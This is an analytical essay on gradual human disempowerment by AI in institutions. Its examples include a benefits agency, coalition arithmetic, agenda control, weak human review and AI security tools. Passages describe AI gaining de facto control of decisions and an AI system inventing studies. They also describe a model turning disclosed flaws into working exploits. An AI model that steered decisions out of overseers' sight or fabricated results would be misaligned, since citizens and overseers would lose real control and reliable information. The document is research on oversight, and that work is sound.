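Much of this disagreement is hard to resolve because "influence" is vague. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure it using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a single decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same theory to work out how people could control AI collectively.

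A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. It is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux track which coalitions are decisive, how many members the minimal ones have, and how many of those members are people rather than AI systems.

Suppose the benefits agency has an appeals committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a case, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as the agency replaces people with AI systems.

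| AI members out of five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-seat committee that decides by majority, ten different groups of three people can win a vote when every member is human. Replacing one person with an AI system removes six of those groups, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the three remaining people can win without AI support only if they all agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can win without any human support, and the two remaining people can no longer win on their own.

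People can hold a majority on a committee and still have less control than their numbers suggest. On a committee of three people and two AI members that run on the same model, the AI members will usually vote alike. If each person is independently as likely to vote for a claimant as against, all three agree in only a quarter of cases. In the rest they split two to one, and the side that the two AI members join wins, so the AI members would settle 75 per cent of cases. Real committee members agree more often than that. If the three people were unanimous in 80 per cent of cases, the AI members would settle 20 per cent. The same thing could happen on a much larger scale, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

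Giving seats to AI systems, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, is one of three pathways in the model. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of the decision. If AI prepares the files so well that the agency cuts the committee from five people to three, two people can now settle what used to take three. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, though all their members are still human. The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI determines the options that people choose between.

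The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. No decision can then go against that coalition's members, including a decision about who decides, which is a good reason to expect the state to last. In an ordinary committee, by contrast, members who lose one vote may be in the majority on the next. The description of the end state also fits some harmless cases, such as a jury that must be unanimous, where the only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. It fits a human dictator as well, so one has to check the coalition's size and members before concluding that AI has taken control.

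### Choosing what the committee sees

AI can control the agenda without having a vote. If all five members of the committee are people and they have three options for shortening the queue of claims, an AI system could still limit their vote to the two options it rates most practical.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hire assessors | Approve small claims automatically | Shorten the form |
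| 2 | Approve small claims automatically | Shorten the form | Hire assessors |
| 1 | Shorten the form | Hire assessors | Approve small claims automatically |

Hiring assessors beats automatic approval by three votes to two, automatic approval beats a shorter form by four to one, and a shorter form beats hiring assessors by three to two. The AI system can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing which pair to put to a vote. All ten minimal coalitions are still entirely human, so a count of seats would show no change.

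Preferences don't usually run in a circle like this. But even if one option would beat both of the others, the system could prevent it from winning by leaving it out. Human clerks and civil servants have always had some of this power. According to RAND, the danger with AI is that people wouldn't know about the excluded options. To test how much this matters, the agency could ask a few experienced staff to list options for a sample of decisions without seeing the AI's list. If the committee often preferred an option the AI had left out, the AI was doing much of the deciding.

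### Does an AI system really hold a vote?

It seems odd to say that an AI system holds a vote if a person can overrule it. If the minister may reverse any decision of the appeals committee, the minister alone is formally decisive, however many seats the AI systems have.

The power to overrule AI matters only where somebody reads the decision, understands it and has a better alternative. Suppose an AI system makes 12,000 decisions a week for a government agency. The minister's office has formal authority to overrule any of them but has time to read only 60, so 199 out of every 200 stand whether they are right or wrong.

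A power can have an effect even if people seldom use it. For example, judges in lower courts write more carefully because an appeal court may reverse them. An AI system has no career to protect, but its developers can correct it after each reversal, as long as somebody tells them. *Who's in Charge?* also points out that deferring to AI is not disempowering in itself. A minister who understands a recommendation and agrees with it is still making the decision. Deference becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts how people see the world or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own.

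RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the agency's assessors changed 12 per cent of the AI's drafts in the first year and 2 per cent in the fifth, the AI may have improved or the assessors may have stopped checking. Supervisors could find out by adding 100 drafts with known errors to the queue each year. If assessors caught 80 of them in the first year and 78 in the fifth, they are still checking and the AI has probably improved. If they caught only 20 in the fifth, the AI is in practice making the decisions, even if the rules assign them to the assessors.

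### Crises that crowd out slow work

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes another way people could lose authority in practice while formally keeping it. Its scenario is set around 2049, after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) has arrived. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, less visible dangers. Sahoo thinks AI would make this familiar weakness hard to escape.

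Sahoo expects that when AI systems select information, they will favour whatever attracts attention, so governments will spend more and more on dramatic short-term problems. He calls this salience capture. Each crisis then takes money and experts away from long-term work until the institution can no longer do it, a loss he calls a capacity cascade. Rebuilding that capacity would mean competing for funds with the next crisis and a cheaper AI system. Meanwhile, AI systems go on applying the values that people gave them years earlier, which he calls value lock-in.

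In the benefits agency, for example, ten people might review whether the rules themselves are fair. When a scandal breaks out over late payments, the director moves all ten to the backlog. The next year there is another scandal. In 2050 the system still applies a definition of disability from 2026, and nobody at the agency has the time or experience to question it. Parliament still votes on the budget each year, but it mostly approves what the AI recommends.

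In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. The simulation assumes a world in which AGI already allocates public money, so no one can check these figures against a historical record.

Sahoo's premises are also open to question. News feeds and social media typically compete for attention, but a system that assesses disability claims has no obvious reason to. Governments sometimes protect long-term work from emergencies, for instance by making central banks and audit offices independent. Sahoo himself proposes constitutional protection for long-term budgets, which would be pointless if the trap were unavoidable. Budget records could show how common capacity cascades are, because in a cascade, spending on long-term work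 would fall with each crisis and not recover afterwards.

### Which losses could governments reverse?

Governments may also lose their power over AI development itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing. Governments would gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict some research and let other countries verify their compliance.

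Barnett lists 15 ways in which this option could disappear and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| What goes wrong | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can't track or monitor AI chips | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Limits on training stop working | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | 0 | 0 | 3 |
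| Restraint becomes politically unfeasible | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The five that he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI capability, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. At the high estimate, it would need about 28 in two years, too few for inspectors to find easily. A finished model is also easy to copy and can run on a small cluster. No government can currently prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

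Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but not almost impossible. As AI spreads through the economy, the army and daily life, restraint would require greater sacrifices, and many people might oppose it. He argues that dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies each make the other a bigger problem, though he considers the companies' influence reversible.

The agreement he describes would stop the development of more dangerous models but let people go on using existing ones, so the benefits agency could keep its claims system. Dependence on today's AI is therefore a weaker obstacle to such an agreement than it first appears, although investors who had paid for future progress would still object. The obstacle would be much bigger if the models that institutions relied on were themselves dangerous, because governments would then have to restrict their use as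 well.

Barnett based his ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early, since they may notice a threshold only after they have passed it. That conclusion is reasonable if the precautions impose little burden, as he believes. But uncertainty about the threshold can't by itself justify a burdensome precaution, because one could make the same argument in any year.

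The political part of Barnett's plan has some precedent. He rates a refusal to accept international inspections as reversible, and he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, so the precedent is more encouraging for tracking chips than for containing a dangerous model that already exists.

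## The argument that AI use weakens institutions

AI could make an institution worse at its job even if the institution keeps its skilled staff, its choice of suppliers and its power to overrule AI. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI makes courts, universities and the press worse at their jobs.

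Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, and "organisation" to mean a particular hospital or court. Institutions in this sense last because people believe in their purpose, learn the work from colleagues and can argue about the rules. Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages all three, even when it works as its developers intended. They blame its affordances, the uses that its design encourages, which include handing over tasks that take skill and judgment.

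### Expertise, decisions and isolation

Staff who hand a task to AI stop practising it, and when AI replaces someone who leaves, nobody inherits what that person knew. An assessor retiring from a benefits agency might show her successor which doctors' letters to read twice, but if AI replaces her, that knowledge is lost. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI learns from old data and so copes badly with change. They think an institution loses either way, because its staff become less skilled when AI is right and have to spend time repairing the mistakes when AI is wrong.

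Their main evidence that people lose skills by using AI is a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments and hospital studies described earlier, which had mixed results.

The claim that an institution loses either way also leaves out how much it gains. Assuming a 40-hour week, the agency's assessors used to spend 96 minutes on each claim and now spend 24 minutes on each draft, which saves 120 hours per 100 claims. If three of those 100 drafts contain errors and each draft takes five hours to repair, the agency still saves 105 hours. It could use 40 of those hours to have assessors decide 25 claims by hand, for practice. Whether expertise erodes therefore depends largely on how the agency uses the time it saves. Hartzog and Silbey expect financial pressure to determine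 that choice, and they may well be right where a finance ministry wants the savings.

They also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points where people would stop and disagree. If an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, patients may learn only that their costs have gone up. Staff can't object to a rule they don't know about, and moral choices pass to the system's developers. They add that an AI system can't show courage because it has nothing to lose. Their example of courage is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack.

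Hartzog and Silbey rely mostly on news reports for evidence. DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, used AI to monitor federal employees, and staff at the Food and Drug Administration said its AI system, Elsa, made up studies. The first is a case of abusive use and the second of inaccurate output, and neither is much evidence that AI stops an institution from reconsidering its rules. Opacity is a better argument, because even the developers of a large model often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. This harm comes partly from the technology itself. An agency could avoid it by using a simpler model whose rules people can read, but such a model probably couldn't read medical files and draft assessments.

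The evidence on isolation is the thinnest. People who take their questions to a chatbot may talk less to colleagues, and a chatbot that flatters them may leave them less able to bear disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI-generated work that makes more work for whoever gets it. Among these recipients, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. In another survey, half of students said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Both surveys measure feelings, and people who are annoyed with a colleague may still work well with them.

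How much AI isolates people depends mainly on how an institution uses it. A chatbot that takes over an agency's telephone line could replace thousands of conversations a week, while a system that reads medical files doesn't replace any.

### Why courts are the strongest case

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives a defendant an unusually long sentence because an AI system has calculated the best length in a way nobody can explain. The defendant can't challenge the reasoning, and nobody can tell whether the next defendant would get the same. A court owes people reasons as well as results, so an unexplained sentence is defective even if its length is right. A hospital, by contrast, may reasonably use a drug that works for reasons doctors don't fully understand, because patients mainly want to get well.

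Hartzog and Silbey fear that university students will skip the effort that would make them experts, that research will drift towards questions with numerical answers, and that students will lose faith in professors who teach with AI. News reporting has to compete for attention with AI text that costs little to produce, and an AI system can't do what a reporter does in risking a job to ask a powerful person an unwelcome question. Much of the harm to the press would happen even if no newspaper used AI, because anybody can publish AI text, so dependence is only part of the problem for newspapers.

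### Is AI itself the problem?

In Hendrix's interview *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), Hartzog and Silbey attribute the harm to the design of AI systems and say it doesn't require misuse. But their essay's closing passage, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), warns about how AI is used, specifically its "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment" without rules to limit it. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the essay but wants "Generative" added to its title because he thinks the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI.

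Hartzog and Silbey also discuss Schmitz and Bryson's proposal for using AI in a bureaucracy without this damage. It requires clear human accountability, staff who can verify that the system works, and no AI where it would make the bureaucracy less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey don't dismiss the idea in theory, but they doubt that institutions will keep to these conditions when people are under pressure to save money and time. They say that even the best deployment would harm an institution, but most of their examples are careless ones. Much of their case therefore depends on a prediction about how people will behave, and an agency that met Schmitz and Bryson's conditions for ten years without getting worse would be evidence against their case.

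### How a human check becomes a formality

Institutions often respond to such worries by having a person approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that people start rubber-stamping decisions when too many cases arrive. People can instead watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its goals and review its overall results. Reviewing results takes much less time, but if the system harms someone, the reviewers find out late.

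If the benefits agency cut its assessors from 120 to 30, a person would still approve every decision, but each assessor would have six minutes per draft instead of 24. That might be enough time to read the draft but not the medical file it is based on.

Reviewers may also trust AI too much. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered automation in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-trust to limited attention. An assessor with a long queue checks most carefully where she expects mistakes. If 97 of the last 100 drafts were right, she has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, so a more accurate system may get less careful supervision.

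Human reviewers may be least likely to correct an AI system's most serious errors. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Suppose 360 of the agency's 12,000 weekly drafts are wrong, 60 of them badly. If assessors correct half of the 300 smaller errors but only a fifth of the bad ones, they correct 162 drafts a week, which looks like active supervision, but 48 badly wrong decisions still go out.

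When a claimant asks why the agency refused her claim, the assessor may say that the draft looked reasonable, the supplier that the model learned from past decisions, and the manager that a trained assessor approved the refusal. All three answers could be true without giving her a reason. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision while AI changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

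Official assurances can make human review sound stronger than it is. One public register of algorithms describes Avola, a tool for caseworkers, as decision support that leaves the final say to a person. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this reassurance shaky, because caseworkers and their managers may believe that Avola simply applies the law and so see no reason to question it. This scenario is hypothetical and doesn't show how caseworkers actually behave.

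Judges seem to defer less to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges followed one risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that several other studies found that judges often overrode such tools. The 70 per cent figure may overstate the tool's influence, since judges would have reached many of the same decisions without it. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

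Dermatologists, by contrast, became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. So over-trust is a danger in some cases but not all. A judge who has heard the case and formed her own view is probably better placed to disagree with an AI system than an assessor who has only six minutes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists ways to make reviewers think for themselves, such as having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation and asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Both take time that the agency hoped to save.

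### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Hartzog and Silbey describe the case in a footnote as AI falsely accusing 30,000 parents and leaving them without recourse. But the model was much simpler than today's AI and couldn't read a medical file or draft a decision. It gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those that scored highly.

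Amnesty International later reported that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They were the human check, but they could not judge whether the suspicion made sense. The scandal fits the argument about nominal review quite well.

It is much weaker evidence that AI destroys institutions, because people did most of the damage. Officials made families repay entire benefits over small mistakes, and for years the courts upheld this harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. An agency without a risk model could have ruined many of the same families, though perhaps more slowly and with less confidence in its choice of whom to investigate.

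### How citizens react when governments use AI

Citizens may lose confidence in an institution that uses AI even if its decisions are good. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail.

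People read one of five versions of each description, chosen at random. In one version, human officials did the work, and in another, AI did it and brought benefits. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a paragraph about one risk: that the government would become too dependent on AI and lose its own capacity, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, people answered questions about their trust in the government, their sense of losing control over its decisions, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

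| Version | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the government depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control. When people also read about any of the three risks, their trust was lower than that of people who read about human officials. Of those who read about human officials, 45.4 per cent felt a loss of control, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who read about dependence.

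Support for AI fell too. Of those who had read about human officials, 45.4 per cent wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read only about the benefits. (The paper also gives 45.4 per cent for lost control, so one of the figures may be a copying error.) Wuttke and colleagues think fewer people in the benefits group wanted more AI because the use they had read about already met their demand. In the three versions that described a risk, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of readers wanted less AI.

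Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". AI that works well wins support and spreads, and then people notice the drawbacks and withdraw their support. Their experiment tested only part of this, because it recorded reactions just after people read a text and did not follow them over time. None of the texts described the faults of human officials, either. People who read that officials are hard to challenge or won't explain themselves might lose trust too, so we can't tell how much of the fall in trust was due to AI and how much to bad news about government.

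If people reacted as strongly to real dependence, their opposition could help prevent lock-in. Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposing forces, and this would be one of them. But voters may not notice an agency's dependence until its assessors have gone.

### Compared with what?

In January 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract. Perlman says they seem to be comparing AI with courts that are always accountable and universities devoted to free inquiry, when real ones often fall short. He also argues that they overlook ways in which AI could help. For example, many people who can't afford a lawyer have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

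Human decisions can also be opaque and inconsistent. A judge can give reasons in open court but omit one that affected the sentence. *Man and machine* describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that a convict's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. The departures included longer sentences for black convicts.

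This doesn't settle the argument in favour of the algorithms, because another study found that some judges outperformed them. The same review also describes a meta-analysis that rated the overall strength of evidence from 22 observational studies as low, since more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. Hartzog and Silbey could also reply that a defendant can appeal against one unfair judge, whereas a court system that adopts an unfair model may repeat its unfairness in every courtroom.

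Horwitz (2026), in *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons*, a review for the law site Jotwell, is more sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey. He thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses their point, which is about the norms that hold institutions together. But he doubts that AI started the decline. Public trust in institutions had been falling for years, and he thinks many of their staff and leaders had stopped defending their rules. He cites 2020, when reporters at the New York Times criticised the paper's opinion editor, James Bennet, and the publisher gave in to them. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. If he is right, removing AI might slow the decline but wouldn't reverse it. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that getting rid of AI would not necessarily fix institutions.

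Horwitz sees Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as taking precautions against an irreversible catastrophe. Which approach makes sense for an agency depends on how hard it would be to go back to human assessors. If the agency could do so within a few months, it can reasonably try AI and see what happens. If going back would take ten years, even a modest chance that Hartzog and Silbey are right is a reason to be careful.

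They write that deploying AI gives an institution a "half-life", but they don't say how long it is. If it were ten years, the institution would lose three-quarters of its strength in twenty, which would be an emergency. If it were 200 years, the institution would lose about 7 per cent in twenty, and budget cuts and scandals would probably matter far more. Studies of reviewers, doctors and programmers have found harm in some settings and little or none in others, and a few have found gains. These results don't support a prediction of destruction, but most of the studies were too short to rule out a slow decline.

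A better test would compare similar agencies that adopted AI several years apart. Researchers could record how many appeals succeed and how long staff stay, and ask assessors to explain a random sample of the decisions they approved.

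## How AI can strengthen an institution's defences

Hartzog and Silbey mainly criticise AI that does an institution's ordinary work, but institutions can also use AI to look for errors, fraud and attacks, to weigh evidence and to help people reach agreement. The best evidence that this works comes from computer security, where researchers can plant flaws in a program and count how many an AI system finds. There is less evidence about fraud, forecasting and negotiation. In every case, an institution becomes safer only if somebody acts on what the AI produces.

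### Finding and repairing software flaws

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Each system received the source code of real programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The system searched for inputs that would trigger a flaw, usually by trying huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and by having a language model read the code. When an input made a program crash, the system wrote a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and tested whether the program still crashed.

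DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in software and patched 43, or 68 per cent of the total. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. An agency that installed one of these systems would probably find and patch fewer flaws, because the totals combine the work of all seven.

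A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a technical analysis of the final, tested two simpler AI tools on the same flaws. They produced 110 patches that passed all the automatic tests, but experts who read them found 46 faulty. Some of the faulty patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by limiting how often a loop could run. Others changed what the program did, and one caused wrong colours at edges in images. The more accurate systems in the final did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong. Two other teams had fewer than a third of their patches accepted, mostly because their systems submitted bad patches in bursts.

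Many of the failures had little to do with how well the AI understood code. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the systems. Another system ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw. *SoK* concludes that a system using only standard methods could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. A hospital that buys such a tool would therefore need engineers to keep it running and programmers who can tell a good patch from a bad one.

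### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it then considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Small groups of volunteers maintain many such projects, although governments and hospitals rely on them.

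Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were serious.

Maintainers repaired flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Most of the others were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) gives the rates as about 25 flaws reported and 1.5 repaired a day. It describes all the reports as verified, but Anthropic says it sent 1,129 of them unchecked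 at maintainers' request.

Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of findings and published his figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Status of the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 |
| In the ledger, not yet reported | 191 |
| Reported, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
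| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| Total | 26,153 |

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the findings were real, because more had been withdrawn than fixed. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm, and the ledger seems incomplete, since Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes. The difference in severity ratings is clearer. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Ratings that mark nearly everything as urgent give a small team little help in deciding what to fix first.

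In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes the more basic objection that the company withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says that details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for delay, but it doesn't explain why the public totals are inconsistent. Anthropic treats the number of patches as a better measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

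Meanwhile, maintainers were struggling with reports from many people using similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70. The developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source reward programme from 1 October and planned to reconsider early in 2027. Poor AI reports thus led curl and Google to close channels that people also used to send in good ones.

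Mozilla, by contrast, has fixed many of the flaws that AI helped it find in its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. When Mozilla later tested Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. One explanation is that Mozilla has paid programmers who know the code and can change it without asking anybody else. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why businesses using one of its products on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

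Volunteer maintainers can benefit too if someone else checks the AI's findings first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A maintainer can work through that many reports, but the checkers had to spend time on the thousands of raw findings.

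Even a finished patch protects nobody until users install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes a US health research official as saying that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A hospital can't restart a ward's equipment whenever it likes, and it has to check that the patch doesn't break anything. The work also adds up across institutions. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* summarises a hypothetical case from IBM and Red Hat in which one flawed component affects 285,000 applications. At 20 hours per application, fixing them separately would take 5.7 million hours.

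Searching for flaws can temporarily increase the danger to an institution that is slow to install patches, because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. An office that installs patches within a day benefits from every discovery, but a hospital that takes 16 months may spend most of that time exposed to a publicly known flaw.

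### Payment fraud and the cost of false alarms

To look for payment fraud, a bank or agency gives an AI system details of each payment, such as the amount and recipient, along with the customer's earlier habits. The system scores each payment for risk. If the score is high, the institution holds the payment and an employee contacts the customer.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is one success, and Anthropic doesn't say how many payments the model checked or how many legitimate ones it flagged. In October 2024, the US Treasury said that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in a year. That figure doesn't show how many honest people waited for a cheque that the system had flagged by mistake.

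False alarms matter because fraud is rare. In a made-up example, the benefits agency makes a million payments a year, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its AI system flags 90 per cent of the frauds and only 1 per cent of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |

Only about one flagged payment in 23 is fraudulent. If the agency's investigators have time for 2,000 flags a year and take them in random order, they will find about 86 of the 500 frauds, or 17 per cent, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one honest payment in 1,000 would help far more than flagging the 50 frauds the system misses, because investigators could then check all of the roughly 1,450 flags.

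Ranking the flags well would also help, as long as higher scores indicate a higher chance of guilt. But the agency has to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of guilt. In this example, an agency that stopped payments because of a flag alone would wrongly cut off 9,995 people a year. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials could not see why an application had scored highly.

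### Auditing every record

Auditors usually check a sample because they can't read everything. The benefits agency settles 624,000 claims a year. If a corrupt official has approved 60 invented claims, an auditor who reads 300 claims chosen at random has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The invented claims may also look ordinary by themselves and become suspicious only when the auditor notices that two of them use the same sentence in the medical report. The chance that a sample of 300 contains two of the 60 is about one in 2,400.

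An AI system could read and compare all 624,000 files. It could list groups of claims that share a bank account, a phone number or an unusual phrase, and the auditor could then open those files and ask the official to explain them. This is better than sampling for finding fraud that leaves traces across many records.

Even a complete set of records can be misleading, because no system will find a complaint that an official never recorded. The AI also finds only the kinds of irregularity that it can recognise, so the auditor should keep reading a random sample of the claims it has passed. This gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the AI has missed, whatever their cause. If three of 1,000 sampled claims contain errors, the AI has probably missed errors in about 1,900 of the agency's claims, although the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 5,500.

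People, or at least a system built on a different model, should do the reading, because a second copy of the same model may miss the same errors.

### Forecasts that change a decision

Institutions also need to judge what is likely to happen. The research organisation Forethought argues that better forecasts would help people prepare for new dangers. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) includes forecasting among several "epistemic" tools, which help people work out what is true.

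An AI forecaster estimates the probability of an event, such as disability claims rising by more than 10 per cent next year, by searching for relevant news and statistics and considering how often similar events have happened. People can check its record with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

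Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested such a system on 914 questions from forecasting websites. It scored 0.179, which was worse than the 0.149 scored by the combined forecast of the people on those websites (lower is better). AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

A ministry would more likely give its own staff an AI assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to make six forecasts. One group could consult an advanced model told to follow good forecasting practice. A second group could consult the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both groups with the advanced model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate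 than the control group.

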